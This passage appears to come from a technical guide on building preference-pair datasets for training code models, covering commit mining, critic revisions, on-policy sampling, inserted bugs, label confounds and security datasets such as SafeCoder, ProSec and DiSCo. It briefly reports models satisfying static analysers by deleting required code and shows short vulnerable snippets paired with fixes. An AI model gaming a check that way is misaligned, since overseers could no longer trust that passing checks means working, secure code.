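The merge requirement adds a human check that Commit-Instruct lacks. A merge shows that the maintainers wanted the change, though not that they wanted it for the reason the classifier assigned. The later filters probably matter a lot, because some of the search terms are very broad. The list for correctness includes "feature", and the one for readability includes "dry" and "solid", which name design principles but are also ordinary words. Relevant changes that the search misses are harder to recover, since a security fix described as "update handler" may never appear in the results.

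The resulting training set has more than 350,000 pairs and covers the same five criteria and eight languages (C, C#, C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Ruby) as the benchmark. Only 126,586 of the pairs, a little over a third, come from commits. Another 77,153 come from a code-search dataset, 54,969 have inserted bugs, and most of the rest come from existing collections of contest solutions and security fixes. All the training commits date from before March 2019, while those in the benchmark are from June 2019 or later and from different repositories.

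Commits show how people improve real code, including in ways that tests can't measure. Their main weakness is missing context, since a function from a large project may depend on helpers missing from the request. The single-file rule also excludes any fix that touches several files.

### A draft and its revision

A builder who already has requests can let models write both sides. In Critic-Evol, the other procedure by Liu and colleagues, a small model writes a draft and a larger one acts as critic:

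1. Llama-3-8B-Instruct writes a program for each of 50,661 requests. The drafter is weak on purpose, so that its programs leave room for improvement.
2. Llama-3-70B-Instruct reviews the program. If it finds no significant weakness, it stops, and the request yields no pair.
3. Otherwise it names a criterion that the draft fails, revises the draft to meet it, and explains the improvement. The revision becomes the chosen response and the draft the rejected one.

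The critic judged 17.9% of the drafts good enough, which left 41,595 pairs of draft and revision. In one pair, the draft counts words with a hand-written loop and the revision uses Python's `Counter` class. In ProSec and DiSCo, two security datasets, models also wrote both the flawed and the repaired code.

This method works for any criterion one can describe, and a revision often stays close to its draft. But the critic both writes the chosen response and decides that it is better. When Liu and colleagues asked the same 70B model to pick the better program in their benchmark, it was right on 96.6% of the security pairs but only 55.7% of the correctness pairs. Its judgment that a revision fixes a bug is therefore unreliable and needs to be checked by running the code.

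They also tried using one model as both drafter and critic. The table gives the percent accuracy of a preference model built on Mistral Nemo and trained on each version of the data.

| Drafter | Critic | Drafts accepted unrevised | Correctness | Efficiency | Security | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 70B | 17.9% | 59.8 | 70.5 | 95.7 | 75.3 |
| 8B | 8B | 27.2% | 58.9 | 58.8 | 87.0 | 68.2 |
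| 70B | 70B | 21.6% | 60.7 | 70.2 | 89.4 | 73.4 |

Liu and colleagues attribute the higher acceptance rates to models' tendency to favour their own output. That may be right, but the table doesn't establish it. The 8B critic is weaker as well as being the same model as the drafter, and a 70B drafter should have more drafts accepted anyway because it writes better code. With the 70B critic held fixed, switching to the 70B drafter lowered results by 1.9 points on average, with nearly all of the loss on security. The much larger drop with 8B in both roles probably has more to do with the weak critic than with self-preference.

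The two procedures are also hard to compare. Liu and colleagues trained four models on each dataset separately. When the models answered with a single letter, all four were 3 to 9 points more accurate on correctness after training on Critic-Evol than on the other dataset, but neither dataset was consistently better on security. Critic-Evol has twice as many pairs, which could explain some of its lead.

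### Samples from the model being trained

Researchers call a pair on-policy if both responses come from the model being trained, and off-policy if they come from elsewhere. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) also counts pairs from a recent checkpoint (a saved state of the model) as on-policy.

The origin of a pair matters because DPO changes the probabilities of the responses in it. If a model builds half of its database queries by joining strings, a pair that rejects such a query lowers the probability of a mistake the model actually makes. A borrowed pair may reject a mistake the model would never make. The chosen responses in borrowed pairs can also be a problem. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) reports that models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote about 80% of the chosen responses in UltraFeedback, a general-purpose preference dataset. Training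 Llama-3-8B-Instruct on these pairs can push it towards answers that are worse than its own.

A fixed dataset also goes out of date during training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that as the model changes, its output looks less and less like the training pairs. Online DPO deals with this by generating new responses at every step, scoring them with a reward model, and pairing the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring one. This requires a labeller that can work inside the training loop, such as a linter, which rules out a team of developers. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* adopts a less demanding compromise, generating one batch of responses before training and mixing it with existing pairs.

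The most direct evidence on code comes from Miao and colleagues, who trained one code model on pairs generated by another. DeepSeek-Coder did worse after training on pairs from CodeQwen1.5 than it had before any preference training. They labelled the pairs using tests, so the result doesn't show whether security or readability pairs would also make the model worse.

In *SIMPLEMIX* (2025), which used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the advantage of on-policy pairs depended on the task. *SIMPLEMIX* measured length-controlled win rate, the share of comparisons a model wins after a correction for response length. On-policy DPO beat off-policy DPO by 7.02 points on coding and 5.72 on mathematics, but lost by 2.85 points on creative writing and 3.29 on personal recommendations. *SIMPLEMIX* attributes the pattern to whether a task has a verifiable answer. If so, on-policy pairs should help with security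 at least where a fix is easy to verify. They could help or hurt readability, which is a matter of taste even in coding tasks.

Two further comparisons point in the same direction, but less clearly. *CroCo* (2026), a study of languages other than English, trained EuroLLM-9B on responses from another model, aya-3B, and kept everything else the same. The gain over the starting model never exceeded 1.7 points, whereas on-policy pairs had won in 10 of 14 settings. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) compares DPO trained on pairs of passing and failing candidates with Target-DPO, a related method, trained on 59,000 ready-made pairs. DPO was ahead on six of seven scores, but the two setups differed in training method as well as data.

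On-policy sampling fails when the model almost never writes a good response. If a fraction $p$ of its responses are secure, the chance that $n$ samples include at least one secure and one insecure response is

$$1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$$

With eight samples, this gives 57% for $p = 0.1$ but only 8% for $p = 0.01$. Most prompts with $p = 0.01$ would therefore yield no pair, and those are the prompts where the model most needs improvement. One solution is to keep the model's own draft as the rejected response and use a stronger model's revision of it as the chosen one.

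A reward model needs a different mix of responses, because it has to score anything the code model might write at any stage of training. Zhu and colleagues therefore collected programs that another model had written during its own reinforcement learning. Because that model improved as it learned, the programs vary widely in quality.

### Defects inserted into good code

One way to make a pair is to insert a defect into good code, which is often easier than repairing bad code. Whoever inserts the defect knows where it is, so the label has a firmer basis than a critic's opinion. Yin and colleagues made their security pairs this way.

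Paul and colleagues had a model insert bugs into the answers in existing training sets. They asked for errors in logic or algorithm, also allowed small syntax errors, and told the model to keep the surface structure of the code. Names and comments could not hint at the bug. They also ruled out security flaws and memory leaks, so that the two responses would differ only in correctness.

The ban on hints matters because a model asked to write a bug may well leave a comment pointing to it, and a reward model could then learn to look for the comment instead of the bug. *RightDiff* (2026) describes Code-Preference-Pairs, a dataset of mutated programs from which error comments and similar traces were removed for this reason.

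An inserted defect can also have no effect. Changing `<=` to `<` does nothing if the two values are never equal, and the pair then labels one of two equivalent responses as better. Running tests catches many such cases, because the original should pass and the damaged version should fail. It is harder to know whether the inserted mistakes resemble those that models make in practice. As with borrowed pairs, a model may learn to avoid an artificial bug it would never have written.

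Using a correct answer to a different question as the rejected response takes even less work. Zhu and colleagues added such mismatched programs to make their reward model more robust, and the code-search pairs in Themis work similarly. Such pairs can train a reward model to check whether code fits the request, but they are useless for comparing security or readability because the two programs do different things.

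### When the two sides differ in other ways

Suppose a stronger model has revised the string-joining `find_user` function from earlier and added some documentation along the way:

```python
def find_user(conn, name):
    """Return the id and name of a user, or None."""
    # A bound parameter keeps the name separate from the SQL.
    query = "SELECT id, name FROM users WHERE name = ?"
    return conn.execute(query, (name,)).fetchone()
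```

The rejected response is the original, which has no documentation. The label is right, but the docstring and comment add roughly 25 tokens, while the security fix takes only a few.

If each of the 25 extra tokens gains 0.2 in log-probability, the chosen log-ratio rises by 5. With $\beta = 0.1$, that alone lowers the DPO loss to 0.474, the same value as in the earlier example, even if the model has become no more likely to use a query parameter. Real training changes all the tokens at once, so the model would probably learn some of each behaviour, adding comments and using query parameters. But if chosen responses have more comments across the dataset, adding comments becomes an easy way to lower the loss.

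Liu and colleagues strip comments from the Critic-Evol pairs by default. When they left the comments in to train their preference models and tested on code without comments, average accuracy fell from 75.7% to 69.1% for Mistral Nemo and from 73.5% to 67.9% for Mistral 7B. Mistral 7B's accuracy fell from 91.8% to 80.2% on security but rose from 59.5% to 63.2% on correctness. Some of the loss may come from this mismatch between the training and test code.

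Formatting can reveal the label too, for instance if the model that writes the revisions puts spaces around operators and the drafts have none. Authorship can also reveal it. In the correctness part of the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, people wrote all the correct programs and models wrote all the wrong ones, so a preference model that only recognised human code would get a perfect score. Actual models score low, though, which suggests that this shortcut isn't easy to use.

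Some ways of choosing pairs introduce differences unrelated to the quality being compared. For each solution with a code smell, Yin and colleagues picked a smell-free solution at random, which gave 9,077 pairs. Two random solutions to a contest problem may use different algorithms, names and data structures, so the smell may be only one of many differences. For part of their speed and memory data, Paul and colleagues compared programs by the same contestant, which keeps much of the personal style constant. They also required the better program to be at least five times as efficient as the other.

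Differences in function cause a further problem. *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025) gives the example of a request with six requirements, A to F. One response meets A, B, C and D, and the other meets D, E and F. The first wins by four to three, but training on this pair may teach the model that E and F are undesirable, since only the rejected response meets them. The paper therefore reverses the requirements that the chosen response misses. When the request asks for the opposite of E and F, the chosen response meets all six requirements and the rejected one meets only D, so the lead grows from one to five.

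Reversal works for requirements whose opposite is also reasonable, such as using a class. It doesn't work for security, because no sensible user would ask for code that is open to injection. If the secure response lacks a feature that the user asked for, adding the feature is the better repair.

### Checking the pair before labelling it

Most of these faults are easy to find. The most important check is to run the same tests on both responses. In a security or readability pair, both should pass, as with the test gate described earlier. The tests have to avoid triggering the flaw itself, though. For example, a test that uses the name O'Brien would crash the string-joining function and cause a good security pair to be thrown out.

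The builder can then strip the comments from both responses and run them through the same automatic formatter. This is often wrong when the criterion is readability, because comments and layout may be what is being compared. In that case the builder should equalise only what the criterion doesn't cover. If developers also use the chosen responses for supervised fine-tuning, stripping teaches the model to write code without comments. Giving both responses the same comments avoids this, provided the comments are true of both.

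The larger the remaining edit between two responses, the more room there is for accidental differences. A common measure is edit distance, the number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one response into the other. No single limit suits every criterion, because a faster algorithm may need a complete rewrite while a security fix may need one line. A better check is to look for pairs whose edits are unusually large for their criterion.

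Liu and colleagues did the opposite when they built the developer-preference part of their benchmark, sampling eight responses per task and keeping the two with the largest edit distance. This gave the annotators something to choose between, but with so many differences, it is hard to tell which one decided the vote.

The request also needs checking, especially if someone wrote it after seeing the code. One of the original requests in the security part of the benchmark asked for a SHA-1 hash because its writer had described the insecure program. SHA-1 is outdated, and the repaired program used the safer SHA-256. The model DeepSeek V2.5 preferred the insecure program, which matched the request. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o write more general requests to remove such hints.

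Training a code model on such a pair could do more harm than a wrong benchmark answer, since it rewards the model for ignoring an explicit instruction. A request can also favour the chosen side, for example by asking for "a parameterised query", and the model then gets no practice in choosing one unprompted. Themis prompts the model that writes the requests to make each one equally likely to lead a developer to either version, and to avoid naming constructs from the code. A simple automatic check is to look for words in the request that appear in only one of the responses.

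Some patterns are visible only across the whole dataset. One test is to count how often the longer response is preferred. If it is preferred in 80% of the pairs, a model can learn to favor length instead of the intended criterion. The same test works for the number of comments or functions. For differences that are harder to count, *DCRM* (2025) uses a model judge to name the three features in which two responses differ most, without telling it which response is preferred. The paper's list of features separates relevant ones, such as correctness and code readability, from irrelevant ones, such as tone and repetitiveness. A builder could adapt the list to code and count how often the intended criterion is among the three features named.

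## Making pairs for security

A commit that fixes a security flaw provides both the insecure and secure versions needed for a pair, but such commits are rare and hard to verify. In *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation*, He, Vero and colleagues (2024) searched public GitHub projects for these commits to build training data for SafeCoder, a method for making models write secure code. They obtained 465 pairs from more than 145 million commits.

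| Stage | What remained |
|---|---|
| Commits searched | 145 million |
| After keyword and size filters | 150,000 |
| Analysed successfully | 25,000 |
| Verified as fixing a weakness | 1,211 |
| After rebalancing and cleaning | 465 |

The filters matched commit messages against keywords for each weakness and excluded commits that changed more than 40 lines or 2 files. He and colleagues then ran CodeQL, GitHub's static analyser, on each repository before and after the change. A commit counted as a fix if CodeQL found a given weakness before it and none afterwards. GPT-4 wrote the request for each pair, describing what both versions do without mentioning security features. One request, for example, is for a function that generates an RSA encryption key. The secure version makes a 2,048-bit key and the insecure one makes a 1,024-bit key, which is too short.

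*PROSEC* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2024) attributes the low yield to most programmers removing insecure code before they commit it, so the flawed version never becomes public. The table suggests another cause, since CodeQL could analyse only a sixth of the candidates, mostly because of missing libraries. If the rest contained fixes at the same rate, analysing them would have added about 6,000.

Even a few hundred pairs can greatly improve security. He et al. combined a few hundred pairs of their own with 803 that an earlier project, SVEN, had checked by hand. Trained on the combined set, a small model, StarCoder-1B, wrote secure code 92.1% of the time, compared with 74.1% when trained on SVEN's pairs alone. But the benefit was mostly limited to the weaknesses covered in the training data. On other weaknesses, security fell by 4 points in one of four models, rose by 10 in another, and barely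 changed in the other two.

SVEN's 803 pairs, which cover nine CWEs in Python and C/C++, are still in use. Both *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors* (2026) and *DeepGuard* (2026) train on them, and *DeepGuard* defends the small dataset as a choice of quality over scale.

Models can write the code instead. In ProSec, the dataset by Xu and colleagues, the model that will be trained writes both responses, while in DiSCo a stronger model writes them.

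### Provoking and repairing a model's own mistakes

Ordinary programming requests seldom expose security flaws. Xu and colleagues found that only about 0.7% of a standard collection of requests led to code with a known weakness. ProSec therefore starts by writing requests that make a chosen weakness likely:

1. For each combination of programming language and CWE, ask a general model (Claude 3.5 Haiku) what kinds of program tend to have the weakness.
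2. Have it combine those situations with ordinary requests from a public collection. The new request has to sound natural. It must not mention the weakness or ask for unsafe code. Out of 10,000 such requests per CWE, keep the 2,000 most varied.
3. Have the target model (the one to be trained) answer each request several times, and check the answers with a static analyser. Flagged programs become rejected responses.
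4. Give the target model each flagged program along with the analyser's findings, and ask for a repaired version. Repairs that the analyser accepts become chosen responses.
5. Drop repairs with syntax errors, repairs that replace part of the program with a remark such as "remain unchanged", and near-duplicates.

The requests cost about five dollars per CWE to write. They led the target model to produce about 25 times as much vulnerable code as ordinary requests did.

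Xu and colleagues illustrate the method with cross-site scripting (CWE-79), in which a web page includes a user's text without disabling any code in it. The ordinary request asks for a Java program that finds the first character in a string that doesn't repeat. The risky version asks for a web application that does this and also displays the original input. In simplified form, the target model writes:

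```java
String text = request.getParameter("input");
out.write("In: " + text + "<br/>");
```

An attacker can put a script in the `input` part of a link. When someone else opens the link, their browser runs the script as though it belonged to the site. The repaired version is:

```java
String text = request.getParameter("input");
out.write("In: " + sanitize(text) + "<br/>");
```

Here `sanitize` stands for a function that replaces characters such as `<` with codes that a browser displays but doesn't execute. The risky request is the prompt, the repaired program is the chosen response and the flawed program is the rejected one.

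The fourth step works because a model can often repair a flaw that someone has pointed out, even if it makes the same mistake when it has only the request. The rejected response is fully on-policy, since the target model wrote it in answer to that request. The chosen response is less clearly on-policy, because the target model wrote it with the flawed program and the findings as extra input and might rarely produce such code from the request alone.

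Xu and colleagues decided against the simpler method of pairing a flagged answer with an unflagged answer to the same request, because a program may go unflagged only because it doesn't do the task. In their example, the request is for a Python program that lists the files in a folder named by the user. The flawed answer adds the folder name to an `ls` command and passes the result to `os.system`, so a user can add a second command after a semicolon. Another answer runs `ls` on a fixed example folder. The analyser doesn't flag it, but it doesn't show how to handle the user's folder name safely.

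The repair in this example would crash the program because it passes a list of arguments to `os.system`, which accepts only a single string. It should call `subprocess.run(["ls", "-la", folder])` instead. None of the filters described for ProSec run the code, so a broken repair like this could become a chosen response. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports that two Qwen2.5 models of different sizes usually removed the flagged pattern but often broke the program when the fix required restructuring.

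### Pairs in which ordinary code wins

If `sanitize` appears only in chosen responses, the model may learn to call it everywhere. That would be a mistake in the command-line version of the Java task, which prints to a terminal. Terminals don't interpret HTML codes, so the input `a<b` would come out as `a&lt;b`. ProSec counters this overuse with a second set of pairs, in which the ordinary code is chosen over the security fix.

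| Type of pair | Request | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | web application | repaired web code | flawed web code |
| Ordinary task | command-line program | ordinary command-line code | repaired web code |

The repaired web code is preferred in the security pair and rejected in the ordinary one, so the model has to use the request to decide whether the code is appropriate. However, the rejected response in the ordinary pair is an entire web application, which is the wrong answer to a command-line request whether or not it sanitises anything. A command-line program with an unnecessary call to `sanitize` would be a better rejected response, because it would teach the model more directly not to sanitise where there is no need.

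Each security pair has several candidate ordinary-task pairs, and ProSec selects those whose chosen responses seem most at risk from security training. Xu and colleagues train the target model on the security pairs alone for 1,000 steps, saving a checkpoint every 100 steps. At each checkpoint, they measure the average log-probability per token of the ordinary code given the ordinary request, and of the repaired code given the risky request. An ordinary-task pair ranks high if its ordinary code becomes less likely while the repaired code becomes more likely.

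The score is a rank correlation known as Kendall's tau. It takes every two checkpoints and considers only whether each log-probability rose or fell between them:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{number of opposite moves} - \text{number of moves in the same direction}}{\text{number of pairs of checkpoints}}$$

The table uses invented log-probabilities at four checkpoints, which make six pairs of checkpoints.

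| Response | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired web code | −0.90 | −0.80 | −0.65 | −0.50 | |
| Ordinary code, version 1 | −0.50 | −0.55 | −0.62 | −0.70 | 1.00 |
| Ordinary code, version 2 | −0.50 | −0.48 | −0.51 | −0.47 | −0.33 |

Version 1 falls between every two checkpoints while the repaired code rises, so all six moves are opposite. Version 2 falls in two cases and rises in four, which gives $(2-4)/6 = -0.33$. Training on the security pairs makes the model forget version 1, so a pair that protects version 1 is more useful than one that protects version 2. ProSec keeps the two highest-scoring ordinary-task pairs for each security pair, then drops the lowest-scoring fifth of the pairs it kept.

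Xu and colleagues also varied how many ordinary-task pairs they used and compared this selection with random choice. Before training, the model wrote vulnerable code 40.8% of the time and solved 42.8% of the programming problems used to measure utility.

| Share of ordinary-task pairs used | Selection | Vulnerable code | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | random | 6.02% | 12.30% |
| 10% | by score | 5.92% | 15.28% |
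| 30% | random | 32.78% | 41.84% |
| 30% | by score | 27.54% | 42.13% |
| 70% | random | 30.92% | 47.26% |
| 70% | by score | 25.58% | 45.12% |

With only a tenth of the ordinary-task pairs, the model wrote almost no vulnerable code, but it also lost most of its ability to solve problems. The two results are probably connected, because a program that does very little contains little for an analyser to flag. Selecting pairs by score lowered the vulnerable share by about five points at the two larger sizes, although random choice gave better utility at 70%. The number of ordinary-task pairs mattered more than how they were selected.

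### What training on ProSec achieved

The main test used 694 requests in five languages from PurpleLlama, Meta's collection of security tests for models. Xu and colleagues trained each model on ProSec and, for comparison, on SafeCoder's data.

| Model | Training pairs | Vulnerable code | HumanEval, several languages | MBPP, several languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | none | 50.57% | 32.39% | 40.53% |
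| Phi-3-mini | SafeCoder | 44.72% | 28.93% | 41.79% |
| Phi-3-mini | ProSec | 33.47% | 34.15% | 44.03% |
| CodeLlama-7B | none | 52.04% | 24.88% | 34.52% |
| CodeLlama-7B | SafeCoder | 40.33% | 27.76% | 35.33% |
| CodeLlama-7B | ProSec | 26.04% | 29.02% | 39.89% |

ProSec gave the lowest share of vulnerable code for both models, and utility rose slightly. The security figures may be too favourable to ProSec, because the same kind of analyser produced both the training labels and the test results. ProSec led SafeCoder by more than 20 points for both models in C, but the two datasets were almost level in Python. SafeCoder's data includes several hundred Python pairs from SVEN, which may explain why the gap was small in that language.

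ProSec is also about seven times as large as SafeCoder's dataset. To separate the effect of size from that of quality, Xu and colleagues trained Phi-3-mini on a random subset of ProSec the same size as SafeCoder's dataset. On a smaller version of the test, the share of vulnerable code fell from 40.8% to 33.1% with SafeCoder, 28.9% with the ProSec subset and 25.0% with the full ProSec. About half of ProSec's lead therefore came from its size. Adding ordinary-task pairs to SafeCoder's data raised utility from 43.4% to 46.1% and left security almost unchanged, so these pairs seem useful with other security datasets too.

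The gains carried over to three other small models, where the share of vulnerable code fell by 7 to 12 points. They depended more on the training method than on the model. On the smaller test, 25.4% of Phi-3-mini's code was vulnerable after training with SimPO, the default, compared with 34.7% after training with DPO. Some of that gap may be due to tuning, since Xu and colleagues searched extensively for good settings only for SimPO.

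An untrained model can also repair its code at each request, with the analyser checking every attempt. Allowing up to five repair attempts reduced the vulnerable share of Phi-3-mini's code to 26.3%, and allowing up to ten reduced it to 19.4%, lower than ProSec's 25.0%. But users then have to wait for the analyser and possibly several rewrites, which is impractical for code completion.

### Having a stronger model write both versions

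*Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* (2025) introduces DiSCo, a dataset of 9,987 Python pairs covering 431 CWEs. GPT-4o wrote all of the pairs, at a cost of about 100 dollars.

If one simply asks GPT-4o for insecure and secure code, it tends to return easy examples of common weaknesses. The builders therefore collected descriptions of 534 security issues from the CWE website and from the manuals of CodeQL and Bandit, a security analyser for Python. They also listed 75 Python libraries that are prone to misuse. Each prompt combines one issue with one library and asks for:

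- a vulnerable program of 20 to 50 lines
- a secure version with as few changes as possible
- a brief reason why each version is vulnerable or secure
- a short request that could lead to either version and doesn't mention the issue

Working in this order gives close control over which weaknesses the dataset covers. The drawback is that the rejected responses are off-policy, because GPT-4o writes the flawed code on demand.

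DiSCo also has few pairs per weakness, about 23 on average against about 51 in SafeCoder's combined data. This may help explain why StarCoder2-7B trained on DiSCo still produced code vulnerable to SQL injection in tests, while the SafeCoder version did not. *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* suggests that DiSCo has too few consistent examples of this weakness.

Broad coverage seems to help with weaknesses missing from the training data, though. In one experiment, DiSCo's builders removed every pair whose CWE occurs in two of their security tests and trained StarCoder2-7B on the rest. On SecurityEval, one of those tests, 16.6% of the model's programs then had at least one security issue, compared with 11.4% after training on all of DiSCo and 56.3% before training. SafeCoder showed little such transfer. The result may overstate how well the model generalises, because many CWEs are closely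 related. For instance, removing pairs about OS command injection (CWE-78) could leave pairs about its parent category, command injection (CWE-77).

The secure versions often contain more than the smallest fix. In one pair, the task is to write a function that downloads data from a web address. The flawed version selects an outdated encryption protocol and turns off certificate checks. The secure version corrects both and also adds a time limit, a check for error responses and an exception handler. The flawed version also passes an argument that the download library doesn't accept, so it would crash before connecting, an error that running both programs would have exposed.

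In the GPT-4o dataset, secure programs average 20.4 lines and flawed ones 17.8, and text that appears only in the secure version makes up 26.1% of that version's tokens. In SafeCoder's data, which comes from real fixes, changes account for only about 9% of all tokens. Real fixes therefore isolate the security difference better than GPT-4o's pairs do, even when GPT-4o is instructed to make few changes.

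### One repair round or three

CodeQL and Bandit flagged 37.4% of GPT-4o's first attempts at secure versions, either because the original flaw was still there or because GPT-4o had added another. The builders sent the findings back to GPT-4o and asked for a corrected version. One round of this reduced the flagged share to 12.7%, and three rounds reduced it to 9.4%.

To find out how much repair is useful, the dataset's builders trained StarCoder2-7B on different versions of the data. They trained all four models with Localized Preference Optimization, which concentrates the preference loss on the tokens that differ between the two responses. They used the Python problems from HumanEval-X, a multilingual version of HumanEval.

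| Training data | Secure versions flagged | Programs with a security issue (SecurityEval) | Problems solved (HumanEval-X) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DiSCo training | | 56.3% | 33.2% |
| No repair | 37.4% | 30.7% | 36.1% |
| One round | 12.7% | 11.4% | 38.9% |
| One round, flagged pairs removed | 0% | 11.7% | 37.9% |
| Three rounds | 9.4% | 12.2% | 36.5% |

The first round helped a great deal. Two more rounds made the data look cleaner to the analysers, but the trained model solved fewer problems and was no more secure. *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* attributes this to over-engineering, where GPT-4o keeps adding protective code until the warnings stop. One of its examples is a function that runs the Unix command `file` to identify a file's type. With shortened names, the version after one round is:

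```python
def file_type(path):
    try:
        return os.popen(f"file {path}").read()
    except Exception as e:
        return str(e)
```

This is still open to command injection, because `os.popen` passes the text to a shell (the program that interprets typed commands). After three rounds it has become:

```python
def file_type(path):
    try:
        quoted = shlex.quote(path)
        done = subprocess.run(["/usr/bin/file", quoted],
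                              capture_output=True, text=True, check=True)
        return done.stdout
    except subprocess.CalledProcessError as e:
        return f"Could not read file type: {e}"
    except Exception as e:
        return str(e)
```

Passing the arguments as a list already fixes the injection, because no shell is involved. The call to `shlex.quote` is a second defence against the same attack, and it introduces a bug. It puts quotation marks around a name such as `my file.txt` for a shell to remove, but there is no shell here. The command then looks for a file with quotation marks in its name and doesn't find it. A preference pair with this version as the chosen response teaches the model to write the bug along with the fix. A shorter repair has neither problem:

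```python
def file_type(path):
    done = subprocess.run(["file", "--", path],
                          capture_output=True, text=True)
    return done.stdout
```

(The two hyphens stop `file` from treating a name that begins with a hyphen as an option.)

The measured harm from the extra rounds is small. The drop from 38.9% to 36.5% is about four of the 164 problems, and the security figures for one and three rounds differ by about five of 605 programs. Another training run could change either result. The evidence that three rounds are worse than one is therefore weak, but there is no sign that they are better, and they take more compute.

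Repair can also remove too much. *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (2026) found that iterative repair seemed to satisfy analysers by deleting or simplifying code, which broke the program in most cases. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, models tended to remove flagged behaviour that the task required, even when prompted to put the specification first. An analyser that checks only for warnings would accept such a repair.

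Flaws that remain after the repair can reappear in the trained model. Many DiSCo programs check a user's login, and GPT-4o often wrote the password into the code itself (CWE-259). Models trained on DiSCo still do this. But removing every flagged pair hardly changed the total number of insecure programs, so a moderate amount of leftover error seems tolerable.

### Building one pair

The following steps combine ProSec's method with checks that neither dataset describes. The example is path traversal (CWE-22), in which a user reaches files outside the intended folder.

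1. Choose the weakness and language, and decide what an attack would look like. Here the attacker asks for `../secret.txt`, where `..` means the folder above.
2. Write a request that makes the weakness likely without mentioning it: "Write a Python function `read_upload(name)` that returns the text of a file in the `uploads` folder."
3. Write two tests. One reads an ordinary file in `uploads`, and the other tries the attack.
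4. Sample several answers from the target model and run the analyser and both tests. A suitable rejected response reads the ordinary file correctly but also lets the attack succeed:

```python
def read_upload(name):
    return (Path("uploads") / name).read_text()
```

5. Give the model this code, a description of the weakness and the findings, and ask for the smallest change that fixes it:

```python
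def read_upload(name):
    base = Path("uploads").resolve()
    path = (base / name).resolve()
    if not path.is_relative_to(base):
        raise ValueError("outside the uploads folder")
    return path.read_text()
```

6. Run everything again. The ordinary file must still be readable, the attack must now fail, and the analyser should report no new weakness. If the repair fails any of these checks, allow one more attempt and then drop the pair or use a stronger model.
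7. Compare the two versions line by line. Remove additions that have nothing to do with the weakness, such as extra exception handlers, and repeat the tests.
8. Add an ordinary-task pair. The request could be for a function that reads a fixed file, `settings.toml`. The chosen response reads it directly, and the rejected one adds a pointless path check.

The attack test is the most valuable addition to the published methods, because it gives the label a basis other than the analyser's warning. If the attack fails against the supposedly flawed version, the warning may have been false. However, someone has to write a test for each request, which is harder for weaknesses that no quick attack can reveal, such as a short encryption key. For those, the builder can check the property directly, for instance by measuring the key's length.

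### Security pairs in 2026

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learn from Your Mistakes*, build pairs from 1,353 C and C++ functions in which programmers had already fixed a security flaw. A language model marks the points in each function where a model is likely to go wrong, such as where the code copies a string. The target model then continues the function from just before one of these points. Each pair has the original function as the chosen response and the target model's continuation as the rejected one.

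The original might use `strncpy`, which limits how many characters it copies, while the model uses `strcpy`, which can write past the end of the available memory. After each round of training, the improved model writes new continuations.

The procedure treats every continuation as worse without checking it. If the model also writes `strncpy`, secure code becomes the rejected response, and this should happen more often as the model improves. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the rejected responses become less challenging over time. They did check the marked points, and agreement with security experts was high (a kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

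They also applied the method to SafeCoder's Python data. On 121 Python prompts, the share of CodeLlama-7B's programs that passed CodeQL's checks rose from 55.0% to 75.8%. SafeCoder's own method reached 73.7%, a difference of only two or three prompts. Without risky points, the new method reached 69.6%. It was weaker on flaws whose cause and effect are far apart in the code, such as using memory after the program has released it (CWE-416).

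*Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* (2026) introduces CODESEC-PAIRS, which matches secure and vulnerable answers to the same prompt. The pairs are meant for finding security-related patterns inside a model and adjusting them directly, but they could also be used for preference training. For some weaknesses, the model rarely wrote vulnerable code under the normal prompt, so there were few same-prompt pairs. The pairs added to fill this gap combine answers to different prompts, so they can't be used as preference pairs.

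Other groups publish requests instead of finished pairs. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) takes vulnerable code from flaw-detection datasets, has a model suggest projects where that code might occur, and turns these into 24,000 requests covering 24 CWEs and five languages. *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards* (2026) turns real vulnerable code into 2,500 tasks for finding flaws, repairing them and writing secure code. Both use reinforcement learning, but a builder who wants preference pairs could use the code-writing requests in place of ProSec's first two steps and have the target model write the flawed programs and their repairs.

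## Making pairs for readability and maintainability

A builder can check a security pair by attacking both versions, but no such test exists for readability, which depends on who reads the code and how the builder defines "readable". Datasets often use maintainability, low complexity or brevity as stand-ins for readability, and each can favour different code.

Readability is how easily a person understands the code, and maintainability is how easily a person can change it later. Complexity here means the number of different routes through a program, and conciseness means how little code there is. The three functions below return the same ticket price for any age. One lists the age groups as conditions:

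```python
def ticket_price(age):
    if age < 6:
        return 0
    if age < 18:
        return 8
    if age < 65:
        return 16
    return 10
```

Another looks the price up in a table:

```python
PRICES = [(65, 10), (18, 16), (6, 8), (0, 0)]

def ticket_price(age):
    for min_age, price in PRICES:
        if age >= min_age:
            return price
```

The last one counts how many age limits the visitor has reached and uses the count as a position in a row of prices:

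```python
def ticket_price(age):
    return (0, 8, 16, 10)[(age >= 6) + (age >= 18) + (age >= 65)]
```

Most programmers would probably find the version with conditions easiest to read. The version with a table is easier to maintain, because a website that displays the prices can take them from the same table, whereas with the conditions someone has to keep two copies of the prices consistent. The one-line version is the least complex and the most concise, but also the hardest to understand. A pair made from the conditions and the one-liner therefore gets opposite labels for readability and conciseness.

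### Counting routes through the code

The usual measure of complexity is cyclomatic complexity. It treats a function as a graph, in which each step is a node and each possible move from one step to the next is an edge:

$$M = E - N + 2P$$

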